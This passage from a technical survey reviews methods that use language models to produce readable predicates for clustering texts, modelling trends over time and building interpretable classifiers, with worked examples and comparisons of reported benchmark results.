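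None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best set of sentences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁴ strings of six words, and most useful predicates are longer than that. Even a pool of 100 candidates contains 17 trillion possible sets of ten. Once the evaluator has judged the whole pool, testing those sets needs no further calls. The clustering method of Wang and colleagues uses integer programming to choose such a set. An exact solution would be the best selection from the pool, but the pool might still lack a better predicate. The theorem of Arnaudo and colleagues has a similar limit, since it concerns how accurately items are scored on a given feature, not whether the list of features is complete.

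## Clustering texts to a stated goal

A request to cluster texts is incomplete unless the user specifies which differences between them matter. A shop could reasonably group the same customer reviews by product, sentiment, language or writing style. With K-means, the result depends on the embeddings, which mostly separate texts by topic. Wang and colleagues instead ask the user to state how to group the texts.

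The task has three inputs: a set of texts, a goal in plain English and the number of clusters, K. The output is K predicates, each with the texts it is true of. In one corpus, the texts are people's comments on machine-written summaries, and the goal is to group the comments by what was wrong with the summary. One cluster might be the comments that mention missing context. In a good output, the predicates relate to the goal, each is true of its own cluster and false elsewhere, and the clusters together cover most of the texts with little overlap.

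### Propose, assign, select

Their algorithm, Propose-Assign-Select, has one stage for each condition. In the first stage, the proposer takes the goal and a random sample of texts and generates up to eight candidate predicates. One prompt can't hold the whole corpus, so the algorithm repeats this with new samples until it has about 30 candidates. Only this stage uses the goal. Next, the evaluator checks every candidate against every text.

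The last stage selects K candidates so that, as nearly as possible, exactly one is true of each text. If m of the selected predicates are true of a text, the text adds to the loss

1 if m = 0, nothing if m = 1, and λ(m − 1) if m is greater than 1.

λ sets how heavily an overlap is penalized relative to a miss, and is 0.5 by default. Wang and colleagues illustrate the stage with an example of five texts, where the algorithm must choose three of four candidates.

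| Text | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Times covered by 1, 2 and 3 | Times covered by 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss | | | | | 0 | 1.5 |

Together, candidates 1, 2 and 3 cover every text once. Replacing candidate 3 with candidate 4 leaves text d uncovered, which adds a penalty of 1, and covers text e twice, which adds a penalty of 0.5.

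Here it is easy to try all four possible choices, but there are 145 million ways to choose 14 clusters from 30 candidates. Wang and colleagues therefore write the problem as an integer programme, for which good solvers exist. Each candidate j has a variable s that is 1 if the algorithm selects it and 0 otherwise, and the s values must add up to K. Each text x has a penalty a, and the programme minimises the sum of the penalties subject to

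a ≥ 1 − m and a ≥ λ(m − 1).

Both constraints are linear, since m is the sum of the s values for the candidates that are true of x. Minimisation lowers each a to the larger of its two limits, which equals the loss above. If three predicates cover a text, the limits are −2 and 2λ, so the penalty is 1 when λ is 0.5.

The overlap penalty prevents a trivial solution. Without it (λ = 0), a predicate such as "is a news story" would cover every text in a news corpus and bring the loss to zero, whatever the other predicates were. When Wang and colleagues set λ to 0, F1 for recovering the topics of *New York Times* articles fell from 70 to 57 out of 100. A greedy method that picked clusters to maximise coverage scored 55.

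The algorithm then proposes new candidates from the texts that no candidate fits, for five rounds in total. With only one round, the score on the same articles was 48. Some texts still fit several of the selected predicates. For example, a report that Germany and the United States have agreed to build an embassy on an empty lot concerns both property development and international politics. When each text must have a single cluster, a language model chooses the best fit from all the selected predicates.

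The user doesn't have to fix K, the number of clusters. Wang and colleagues also tried adding 10 to the loss for each cluster selected. On an encyclopaedia corpus with 14 topics, the programme then selected 8 clusters. On average, the closest cluster contained 59% of a topic's articles, compared with 62% when the programme had to select 14 clusters.

### Corpora with several correct groupings

Wang and colleagues used corpora with more than one set of labels to test whether changing the goal changes the clusters. Their *New York Times* articles are labeled by topic (nine labels) and by location (ten labels). They also had language models write 1,024 short texts, 16 for each combination of four topics, four languages and four styles (tweet, screenplay, rap and poem).

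They compared the algorithm with latent Dirichlet allocation and with K-means on two kinds of embedding. One of the embedding models, Instructor, accepts an instruction along with the text, so they gave it the goal as the instruction.

| Corpus and goal | Random clusters | Latent Dirichlet allocation | E5 embeddings | Instructor embeddings | Propose-Assign-Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, topic | 14 | 51 | 67 | 69 | 70 |
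| News, location | 13 | 40 | 55 | 54 | 76 |
| Synthetic, topic | 27 | 28 | 96 | 77 | 98 |
| Synthetic, language | 27 | 83 | 27 | 25 | 97 |
| Synthetic, style | 27 | 25 | 27 | 25 | 31 |

Instructor scored 25 when the goal was language. A perfect grouping by topic would get the same score, because each topic in the synthetic corpus has the same number of texts in every language. Instructor apparently kept grouping the texts by topic, or by something else unrelated to language, despite the instruction.

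Latent Dirichlet allocation also did well at clustering by language, because it uses word counts and texts in different languages share few words. But it grouped the texts by language even when the goal was to group them by topic, so it scored only 28 on topic. Only Propose-Assign-Select did well on both.

When the goal was to cluster texts by location, all ten predicates in one run named the right country, but their F1 scores ranged from 94 for Italy to 48 for the United States. The errors must therefore come from assigning texts to the predicates. The United States may have scored low because an American newspaper's articles about other countries often involve the United States as well.

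Clustering by writing style was much harder. The default proposer, GPT-3.5, suggested "has a writing style of health and wellness advice", which describes a topic. Stronger models raised the score from 31 to 45. One of their predicates described rhymes and rhythm, a fair match for rap, but another described the use of foreign languages, so even GPT-4 had trouble separating style from other differences between the texts.

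### Human judgements and uncovered texts

Wang and colleagues also collected 12 problems without labels, including customer complaints, reviews of lecturers and arguments about why spanking is bad. They used GPT-4 as the proposer and Claude 1.3 as the evaluator, with eight clusters per problem. Crowd workers saw a text and the explanations of two clusters, only one of which contained it, so guessing would be right half the time. With this method, the majority of three workers picked the right explanation 80% of the time, compared with 71% for Instructor and 56% for latent Dirichlet allocation.

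The explanations for the two baselines were lists of five keywords, while those for Propose-Assign-Select were phrases of about five words, so the test compares styles of explanation as well as clusters. The test also sampled texts only from clusters. This excluded the many texts that Propose-Assign-Select did not assign to any cluster, whereas the baselines had to assign every text to one.

In a second test, the researchers judged which explanations were more relevant to the goal, without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred Propose-Assign-Select's explanations in 30% of comparisons and Instructor's in 12%, with the rest tied. Against latent Dirichlet allocation, the figures were 51% and 13%.

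On average, the eight predicates covered only 66% of the texts, and 60% of the texts fit exactly one predicate. Wang and colleagues call the incomplete coverage a key limitation, but they also argue that forcing a text into a cluster it doesn't fit makes the cluster less coherent and gives only an illusion of full coverage. An analyst who knows that a third of the complaints fit no category can read some of them or ask for more clusters.

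This defence assumes that the evaluator is right about which texts don't fit. In a separate test on encyclopaedia articles, Wang and colleagues gave flan-t5-xl the correct topic descriptions. It accepted almost no articles from other topics, but on average it found only 61% of the articles that belonged to a topic, and 26% of those about artists. Low coverage can therefore also mean that the evaluator is too cautious, as one might expect when it is instructed to answer "No" if uncertain. Claude 1.3 was probably better, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how many of its rejections were mistakes.

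### Clustering as a likelihood

Zhong and colleagues instead derive their clustering model, used in the earlier example of sports and politics stories, from the predicate-conditioned distribution. Each text gets a large weight, τ, on its own cluster's predicate and a weight of zero on the others. If τ is 10, a text that satisfies the predicate is about 22,000 times as probable as one that doesn't. As τ grows, the probability of the texts that don't satisfy it approaches zero, which is why each text in a cluster of n adds log n to the loss.

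Without the background cluster of all N texts, a text that satisfies none of the predicates would have zero probability and infinite loss. The background cluster plays the same role as the uncovered texts in Propose-Assign-Select.

Compared with leaving its members in the background, a cluster of n texts lowers the loss by

n × log(N/n).

With 1,000 texts, the saving is 46 for a cluster of 10 texts and 230 for a cluster of 100. It peaks at 368 for a cluster of about 368, then falls to 95 for a cluster of 900 and to zero for a predicate that is true of every text, such as "is a news story". The model therefore doesn't need a λ to rule out such predicates.

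In the five-text example, the likelihood gives the same answer as the integer programme. Its loss is 2.77 for candidates 1, 2 and 3, and 3.69 for candidates 1, 2 and 4. But the likelihood treats overlap differently, assigning a text that fits two predicates to the smaller cluster with no added penalty.

Suppose the first chosen predicate is true of 50 out of 100 texts, and there are two candidates for the second. One is true of 10 of those same 50 texts, and the other is true of 5 of the other 50.

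| Second predicate | Likelihood loss | Integer programme's loss (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True of 10 texts already covered | 409.8 | 55 |
| True of 5 texts not yet covered | 410.9 | 45 |

The overlapping cluster has a slightly higher likelihood because it describes ten texts more precisely, while the integer programme selects the cluster that covers new texts. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who expects separate categories will find the overlapping cluster confusing.

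### Steering the clusters, and building a taxonomy

The likelihood doesn't include the user's goal, so Zhong and colleagues added it to the proposer's prompt. They did this when clustering mathematics problems, and their method recovered the problems' five subareas. One predicate was "requires geometric reasoning", though the problems it describes usually contain neither "geometric" nor "reasoning". For comparison, they ran K-means on embeddings of the same problems and listed the words that best predicted each cluster. One list, "asy, draw, axis, operatorname, tabular", consisted largely of typesetting commands. They did not try a second goal on the same problems, so it isn't clear how much the goal in the prompt contributed.

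Their largest example is a taxonomy of opening messages to ChatGPT from the WildChat collection. They fitted six clusters, then split every cluster of more than 32 messages into four subclusters. The six clusters were requests for code, screenplays, image-generation prompts, information on a topic, feedback on a text, and help with writing or editing. Many of the subclusters are sensible. For example, the code cluster divides into data processing, debugging, interface design and new scripts.

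Other parts of the taxonomy overlap. Writing dialogue is a subcluster of both screenplays and help with writing, and the same message is an example in each. Rewriting existing content appears under screenplays, help with writing and feedback. Some subclusters are also misplaced. Summarising a document is under feedback, and a question about styling a web page is under information instead of code. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and suggest penalising overlap more heavily and steering the proposer towards true subcategories.

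The method makes such errors likely because it splits each cluster separately, so two clusters can end up with the same subcluster, and the loss doesn't require a subcluster's predicate to be a special case of its parent's. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding the parent's predicate to the goal when they split a cluster, but this helped only partly. In their taxonomy of arguments against spanking, "discusses the cycle of violence" appears on both the first and second levels, and "employs rhetorical questions" isn't a type of argument.

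### Later systems that write the categories first

Several newer systems follow Wang and colleagues in having a language model write the categories first and then assign the texts to them. *ClusterFusion* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on choosing and ordering the texts that the model reads before it writes the categories. It groups texts with similar embeddings, samples evenly from the groups and sorts the sample so that similar texts are next to each other. GPT-4o then writes exactly K topics with definitions in one prompt, and separate calls assign each text to a topic.

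Clustering accuracy depends heavily on the order of the texts. On a set of tweets, accuracy averaged 71.6% when the texts were in random order and 87.1% when they were sorted, though the sorted result varied by several points between runs. Accuracy is the share of texts in the right cluster after the best one-to-one matching of clusters to labels.

The user can add background knowledge and preferences to the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested this on 406 YouTube comments about OpenAI's Codex, which people had sorted into 26 categories, and on 6,410 reviews of Adobe's Lightroom app.

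| Corpus | Best earlier method | ClusterFusion without added guidance | ClusterFusion with guidance | ClusterFusion with the true topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex comments | 44.5% | 53.8% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| Lightroom reviews | 71.5% | 78.2% | 83.5% | about 92% |

For the Codex comments, the guidance listed competing products so that the model could classify "Anthropic is in trouble" as a remark about a competitor. It also included an instruction to group comments about the presenters and their props, including a salad bowl, in a single cluster. That cluster matches one of the 26 human categories, so part of the improvement comes from giving the model part of the answer. Real users have such knowledge and preferences, though, and a K-means user has no comparable way to supply them. Guidance made almost no difference on general benchmarks.

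In the last column, people supply the categories and the language model only assigns the texts. Accuracy is much higher, so in this system the proposer limits the results more than the evaluator does. Assignment was more of a problem in Propose-Assign-Select, but its evaluator was flan-t5-xl, a far weaker model.

ClusterFusion also describes its clusters better than methods that cluster first and name the clusters afterwards. Xu and colleagues measured the similarity between the embeddings of each cluster's name and the matching human category. On the Codex comments, ClusterFusion averaged 0.52, and the other methods averaged 0.27 to 0.29.

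*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) replaces the fixed sequence of steps with a team of agents. The user gives a range for the number of clusters and, optionally, a goal. Six or seven agents propose categories after reading different samples of the corpus, and another agent merges their lists. Other agents test the categories on texts that no agent has seen, investigate problems, and recommend merging or splitting clusters. A coordinating agent decides what to do next. Finally, a cheaper model assigns each text to one category or to "none".

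They measured the results with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings by checking whether pairs of texts that share a cluster in one also share a cluster in the other. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. Every method that needed the true number of clusters was given it. Across seven benchmarks, their system averaged 0.56, a 47% improvement over the 0.38 of the best earlier method, K-means on newer OpenAI embeddings. Much of the improvement comes from CLINC150, a set of requests to a voice assistant in which 18% of the texts belong to no category, because K-means has to assign even those texts to a cluster. Without that dataset, the improvement is about 33%.

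Two of the benchmarks contain the same 2,974 requests to an assistant, labelled once with 60 intents and once with 18 broad domains. When Löwe and Silcock gave no range for the number of clusters, their system found 57 clusters for intents and 16 for domains, with scores of 0.70 and 0.59. Two earlier systems used the same prompt for both tasks. One found 15 clusters for intents and 12 for domains, and the other found 172 and 476.

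Another test complicates this apparently good evidence that the system follows a goal. Löwe and Silcock ran the system without the goal but still gave it a range within 20% of the true number of clusters. The average score fell by 0.05, entirely because of CLINC150, where the score fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On the 60 intents, it rose from 0.55 to 0.68. Scores on CLINC150 also vary more between runs than those on any other dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a single run is weak evidence about the effect of the goal. In the normal runs, the coordinating agent's prompt also contained the dataset's name, which may have hinted at the intended categories.

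The variation on CLINC150 comes mainly from the "none" label, which covers 1,000 requests that belong to no category. In one run, the agents treated the leftover requests as a gap and created clusters for trivia and household advice, which took in many of these requests. The system assigned 711 of the 1,000 to some cluster in that run and 109 in another. The extra clusters were coherent, and a user exploring the data might have wanted them. Whether a text should stay uncovered depends on the user's purpose, so a goal needs to specify what is out of scope as well as what to group by.

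Grouping texts by something other than topic is still difficult. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, the system scored only 0.08, or about 0.24 when Löwe and Silcock left out the comments without an emotion. The system is also expensive: at normal rates, the agents cost $224 to $292 for the seven datasets, and assigning the texts cost about $22 more, although a $100 monthly subscription covers the agents' work.

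No published work compares ClusterFusion or Agentic Clustering with Propose-Assign-Select. Both have a model choose one category from a list for each text, so their categories aren't strictly predicates. Whether a text belongs to a category depends on the other categories in the list, and rewriting one definition can change the members of another cluster. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assigns texts to clusters in the same way, and its prompt includes a warning not to simply choose the most generic cluster, which is necessary because several descriptions can be true of the same text.

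### Embeddings that follow an instruction

Other methods still cluster embeddings but use a language model to improve the embeddings or the clusters. *LEDGER* (2026) reviews these methods. One prompts a language model to decide whether selected texts belong together and uses the answers as constraints on the clustering. In another, ClusterLLM, the model is given three texts at a time, and its answers are used to fine-tune the embeddings. If the language model affects only the clustering step, the result still depends on the original embeddings.

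Other researchers have built embeddings that change with the user's instruction, as Instructor's were meant to. The system in *Answer is All You Need* (2024) can group Yelp reviews by product or by how much detail they give, depending on the instruction. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) tests its embeddings on news articles that can be grouped by topic or location, much as Wang and colleagues did.

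The largest reported gain is for shopping data. In *CIM-Embed*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Amazon products, each with a picture, a text and an instruction such as to group by colour, by material or by both. They trained it to give two wooden cups of different colours similar vectors if the instruction is about material and dissimilar ones if it is about colour. A standard algorithm then clusters the vectors without needing the number of groups in advance.

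CIM-Embed averaged a V-measure of 95.0 on 449 grouping tasks with product types not in the training data. A score of 100 means the clusters match the true groups exactly. The best general-purpose embeddings scored 53.1, but they had no training on this kind of task. Further tests on playing cards and artificial scenes showed that a model can produce better clusters without reliably changing its grouping when the instruction changes.

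CIM-Embed needs only one pass per product and instruction, so it avoids judging every candidate on every item. However, its clusters have no descriptions. A proposer could write some afterwards, but they would only label groups that the vectors had already determined.

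## Modelling how a stream of texts changes over time

A clustering model does not use the dates of the texts, so a shop that clusters its customer messages may learn that a tenth of them concern late deliveries, but not that it received most of those messages in December. The time-series model of Zhong and colleagues looks for predicates whose frequency changes over time. In Zhong's illustration, a historian studying images posted to Twitter between 2016 and 2024 would hope to find a jump in medical images in 2020 and in images of athletes every four years for the Olympics.

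### The likelihood

The texts x₁, x₂ and so on are in order of time, with one text per step. The K predicates stay the same throughout, but each step t has its own list of weights, wₜ. Given those weights, the text at that step follows the predicate-conditioned distribution. The weights themselves follow a random walk, in which each step adds normally distributed noise with variance 1/λ to the weights of the step before. The loss is

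L = Σₜ −log p(xₜ given φ, wₜ) + (λ/2) Σₜ ‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖².

The first sum is small when the weights at each step give high probability to the text that arrived at that step. The second sum comes from the random walk and adds up the squared changes in all K weights. Because the changes are squared, one jump of 2 adds twice as much to this sum as two successive jumps of 1, so the model fits gradual changes more readily than sudden ones.

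The distribution at every step covers the whole dataset, so a weight of zero means that a predicate is as common at that step as over the whole period. A predicate whose frequency never changes keeps a weight of zero, so including it does not reduce the loss. If 30% of messages ask for code every month, the model may therefore omit "asks for code", even if that use is important.

Once the predicates are fixed, the loss is convex in the weights, so gradient descent can find their best values. The general algorithm described earlier searches for the predicates.

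### Choosing λ

Suppose a clinic receives ten messages a day for three days, and "mentions flu symptoms" is true of 12 of the 30. The daily counts might be 2, 8 and 2, or 3, 6 and 3. If the 12 messages fell on the three days at random, counts at least as uneven as 3, 6 and 3 would occur 45% of the time, but counts at least as uneven as 2, 8 and 2 only about 1% of the time. So 2, 8 and 2 is probably a real spike, while 3, 6 and 3 could easily be noise. The table gives the share of flu messages that the model fits to each day, if messages from the same day have the same weight.

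| λ | Fitted shares when the counts are 2, 8, 2 | Fitted shares when the counts are 3, 6, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20%, 80%, 20% | 30%, 60%, 30% |
| 0.1 | 22%, 75%, 22% | 31%, 58%, 31% |
| 1 | 31%, 58%, 31% | 36%, 49%, 36% |
| 10 | 39%, 43%, 39% | 39%, 41%, 39% |

With a λ of 0.1, the model preserves the spike but also makes the noise look like an outbreak, while a λ of 10 removes the noise and nearly all of the spike. The curve alone doesn't show whether a spike is real, since a real spike with a λ of 1 and noise with a λ of 0.1 both give 31%, 58% and 31%. More data helps, because the first sum grows with the number of messages and the penalty doesn't. With 100 messages a day in the proportions of the real spike, even a λ of 10 would leave a peak of 58%.

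### Recovering known waves

For their benchmark, Zhong and colleagues used the model itself to sample 2,048 translated *New York Times* articles. The 12 reference predicates are the four topics, four locations and four languages of the classification test. Each predicate's weight follows a wave between −1 and 1 that completes one cycle over the dataset, and the peaks come at different times. When the weight is 1, an article that satisfies the predicate is 2.7 times as probable as an otherwise similar one that doesn't. When the weight is −1, it is 0.37 times as probable. Three simpler datasets vary only the topic, the language or the location.

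As a control, they also ran the algorithm on the same articles in random order.

| Method | Topic, F1 | Language, F1 | Location, F1 | All three, F1 | Average F1 | Average surface similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Without relaxation | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Without refinement | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
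| Shuffled order | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Plain prompting | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Shuffling removes only the trends and leaves the texts, embeddings and proposer unchanged, so the fall from 0.64 to 0.47 shows that the algorithm uses the order of the texts to choose its predicates. The fall occurs on all four datasets (p = 0.006, one-sided paired t-test).

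The evidence is weakest on language, where the score falls only from 0.62 to 0.52 when the order is shuffled. A proposer given articles in four languages is likely to generate predicates about the languages whether or not their frequencies change. The possible scores also span a fairly narrow range. If each language accounts for a quarter of the articles, a useless predicate that is true of every article has an F1 of 0.40. The algorithm leaves out the redundant fourth language, so even three perfect predicates would average only 0.75 across the four languages. Surface similarity separates the two runs more clearly, at 0.70 for the true order and 0.45 for the shuffled one.

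The benchmark also favours the method, because its trends are smooth waves generated by the model being fitted, and real trends may not be. Both scores assess only the predicates, not whether the fitted weights rise and fall at the right times, which analysts of trends most want to know.

### A trend in messages to ChatGPT

Zhong and colleagues then fitted four predicates to 1,000 opening messages from WildChat. They highlight one trend, a rise in requests for writing or content creation, such as stories based on a prompt.

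The curve they plot for each predicate is a running average of the evaluator's answers instead of the fitted weight:

fₜ = 0.99 fₜ₋₁ + 0.01 d(xₜ),

starting from the average over the first 100 messages. To make a confidence band, they shuffled the messages 100 times, recalculated the curve each time and shaded the area between the highest and lowest values. They call this a 99% confidence interval, but it shows how far the curve would wander if there were no trend, and not how uncertain the observed curve is. At any one point, a new shuffled curve would fall outside the band about 2% of the time, and it would have many chances to do so over 1,000 messages. The search also selected these predicates because they vary over these particular messages, so even noise could produce a curve that leaves the band. Refitting the whole model to shuffled messages would show how often that happens.

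The sample is too small to reveal modest or brief changes. The running average carries about as much information as a simple average of 200 messages. For a predicate that is true of 20% of messages, the band would extend roughly 7 percentage points either side, so a real change of 5 points would usually stay inside it. If the sample were spread evenly over a year, it would contain fewer than three messages a day, and a one-day spike would not show.

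Later work with far more data supports the direction of the trend. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used a language model to assign WildChat conversations to nine kinds of intent. Up to September 2024, text generation rose from 22.8% of conversations to 55.3%, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. The text generation category includes any request to write or revise text, so it is broader than the predicate about stories.

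A trend of this kind can come from people changing their habits or from a change in who is writing. Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that most of the overall change came from new users who behaved differently from the start. The time-series model has no variable for who wrote a text, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

### A recommender that drives users away

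The second application is a simulated social platform that starts with equal numbers of liberal and conservative users. In each of ten rounds, the platform draws 2,000 tweets that vary in political slant and in how engaging they are. It trains a classifier to predict whether a random user will like a tweet, and promotes the top 20%. Users then stay or leave depending on what the platform promotes. Each round multiplies the ratio of liberal to conservative users by b/a, where a is the share of promoted tweets that are not liberal and b is the share that are not conservative.

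For example, if a is 80% and b is 60%, the ratio falls by a quarter, so the liberal share drops from 50% to 43% in one round and, if a and b stay the same, to 36% in the next. In the simulation, losing liberal users also changes the classifier's training data, so the classifier favours conservative tweets even more and gives less weight to how engaging a tweet is.

GPT-4o turned the simulated data into tweets, and the time-series model fitted three predicates to the promoted tweets. "Expresses patriotic sentiments" and "champions specific policies" became more common, and "poses a question to engage the audience" became less common. Zhong and colleagues match these to the three trends planted in the data, in which promoted tweets became more conservative, more often political and less engaging.

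The paper describes the recovery as exact, which somewhat overstates the result. The predicate about patriotism is only a proxy for conservatism, and the one about questions presumably reflects a device GPT-4o used to make tweets engaging. The paper reports no F1 for this run, and the number of predicates equals the number of planted trends. The model also detects only the trends, not the feedback loop behind them, since a platform whose users became more conservative for outside reasons could produce much the same curves.

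### Comparison with dynamic topic models

The standard older method, the dynamic topic model (Blei and Lafferty, 2006), allows the words of a topic to change over time. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) gives the example of a topic whose main words shift from "desktop", "computer" and "software" to "smartphone", "app" and "cloud". The reader has to decide whether this is still the same topic. A predicate such as "discusses consumer technology" keeps one meaning, and only its weight changes. But it would not show the move from desktops to smartphones unless the search found a separate predicate for each.

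Some recent systems fit a dynamic topic model and then use a language model to describe the results. In *DTECT* (2025), the language model writes a label of two to five words for each topic, based on the topic's most probable words over time. In *Narrative Shift Detection* (2025), it explains the changes that the topic model finds. These systems learn the topics jointly with their trends, but the labels and explanations do not affect the fit. It is unknown how predicates compare with these systems in accuracy, because the benchmark of Zhong and colleagues does not include a dynamic topic model as a baseline.

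### Tracking categories that are fixed in advance

Most recent studies of chatbot use define the categories first and then measure how often each occurs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) defined 24 categories in a prompt, classified about 1.1 million sampled ChatGPT conversations and plotted 28-day averages. Writing fell from 36% of use in July 2024 to 24% a year later. This suggests that the rise in WildChat is a poor guide to ChatGPT users in general, although the two datasets cover different periods. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* continues this monitoring with messages up to September 2026.

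Their sample averages about 2,700 conversations a day, more than Zhong and colleagues used in total. Fixed categories make this scale practical because each message needs only one call per set of categories, not one per candidate predicate. They also make different datasets comparable, but a new kind of use can go unnoticed if it is assigned to an existing category.

The Australian part of WildChat may contain an example. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's categories to 37,845 conversations. "Self-Expression", which includes chitchat and role play, generally made up less than 10% of conversations until late 2024 and reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people had begun to use ChatGPT for more personal conversations. However, Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the full WildChat collection consists of prompts built from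 templates, many of them apparently sent by software. The most common template, with about 200,000 copies, sets the rules for a chatbot in a video game's group chat, and its copies spiked after September 2024. If many of the Australian conversations also came from templates sent by software, a few programs account for part of the rise. A learned predicate, unlike OpenAI's categories, could have described the template itself.

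Another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studies conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It combines OpenAI's categories with about 50 topics per country, learned by clustering embeddings. The clustering doesn't use dates, so it may miss a small topic that grows quickly. The paper's monthly trends leave out months with fewer than 20 conversations, but even with 20, the standard error of a share can be 11 percentage points.

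In *TL;QR* (Hublet, Krsmanović and colleagues, 2026), the user writes both the predicates and the pattern to look for, such as a political group whose critical speeches overtake its supportive ones within 180 days. A language model judges single passages against the predicates, and a program counts the results by exact rules. This method had F1 scores of 1.00, 0.68 and 1.00 on three synthetic tests. When a second language model did the counting, from judgements of the same predicates, the scores were 0.33, 0.03 and 0.11. This is good evidence for leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software, as models with predicate parameters also do.

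Even when the counting is exact, the language model's judgements can be wrong. Hublet and colleagues searched ten years of European Parliament debates for groups that had turned against the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. A keyword filter and a relevance check reduced 442,593 speeches to 186, and the search cost about $1. The search reported five shifts. Hublet and colleagues read the speeches and rejected one of the shifts, by the Greens, because it was based on a single speaker's doubts about how well the law was working. They estimate that about a third of the speeches the model marks as critical are not. With so few speeches, one such mistake can create or remove a majority, and it stays in the count for the next 180 days.

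## Classification and regression: how much accuracy a readable model gives up

Readable clusters scored about as well as those from K-means. Classification and regression are a harder test because the baselines include models trained only to predict the label.

### What to compare

A fair test trains several models on the same texts and scores them on the same held-out texts. Suppose a model with ten predicates classifies 80% of texts correctly. That is disappointing if a regression on word counts also reaches 80%, since word counts need no language model and people can read their weights too. A linear model on embeddings shows how accurate a linear model can be when its features don't have to be readable, and a fine-tuned neural network shows roughly how well the texts predict the labels. The test should also include a language model asked directly for the label, since the evaluator could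 have been used that way. Finally, the test should include predicate models of several sizes, because one with 200 predicates might match the network, but few people would read them all.

None of the tests below includes all of these, so the cost of readability has to be pieced together.

### Text bottleneck models

The widest comparison, and one of the oldest, comes from *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023). In its method, GPT-4 builds a list of up to 30 concepts by examining the current model's mistakes. For example, a model whose only concepts are food and atmosphere can't separate two restaurant reviews that praise both, even if one gave three stars and the other five. If the three-star review complains about a short menu, adding "menu variety" would separate them. The system keeps a new concept only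 if it improves the fit.

GPT-4 also scores each text on each concept as +1, 0 or −1, so a concept carries slightly more information than a true-or-false predicate. A linear or logistic regression then predicts the outcome from these scores. Most of the 12 datasets had 250 training texts and 250 test texts.

| Model | Sentiment, 3 tasks | Other classification, 6 tasks | Ratings, 3 tasks (mean squared error) |
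|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (naive Bayes) | 64.3% | 49.4% | 1.78 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 79.1% | 67.1% | 1.12 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.5% | 71.8% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4, shown up to ten examples | 84.0% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 82.3% | 0.59 |
| Readable concepts | 89.6% | 74.5% | 0.67 |

The readable model averages 79.5% accuracy over the nine classification tasks, about five points below the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and level with GPT-4 answering directly. Most of the gap with GPT-3.5 comes from sorting patents by subject (46% against 60%) and spotting fake news (76% against 95%).

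The small training sets probably make the readable model look better by comparison. BERT and DeBERTa have to learn each task from 250 texts, while GPT-4 can already recognize a good restaurant review. With thousands of labelled texts, the fine-tuned networks might well outperform the readable model.

Some of the concepts also came close to restating the task. Three of the authors checked the concepts for six of the datasets and found that 15% leaked the label and 25% were redundant. If a concept is whether a review is favourable, the readable model is relying on GPT-4 to answer the original question. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) describes a similar problem with images. With enough training data, concepts taken from WordNet and Wikipedia gave slightly higher accuracy than those GPT-3 wrote, but they tended to repeat the class names instead of describing the classes.

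### Predicting brain activity

The best regression example is a neuroscience paper, *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024). It used brain scans of three people who each listened to more than 20 hours of podcasts. GPT-4 wrote 674 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", and smaller language models answered them for every stretch of ten words. A regression then used the answers to predict activity at about 100,000 points in the brain.

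The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity. Brain scans are noisy, so the comparison with other models matters more than the correlation itself. The question-based model did 26% better than an established readable model with 985 features based on word co-occurrence, and 5% better than BERT embeddings, but 7% worse than the best embeddings from the much larger LLaMA models.

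Benara and colleagues also varied the number of questions. For one listener, 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 word features and about 0.136 for the full set of questions. A list that fits on a page therefore kept about nine tenths of the full set's correlation. Some of its weights also made anatomical sense. For example, the question about physical settings had its largest weights in brain areas that earlier research had linked to places.

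Asking hundreds of questions about every text takes a lot of computation, and several later systems avoid this. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) trains a single model to answer all the questions. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) scores each concept by the similarity between its embedding and the text's, then corrects the scores with the training labels. The corrected score is zero if the concept and the text belong to different classes. The paper reports that this method is more accurate than using a language model's annotations and takes a tenth of the time.

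However, the correction changes what the scores mean. Suppose "great food" is a concept for positive reviews, and a negative review praises the food but not the service. The correction sets the review's "great food" score to zero, so the network is trained to score the review as if it didn't praise the food. The feature then partly predicts the label, which improves accuracy but makes the feature's name misleading.

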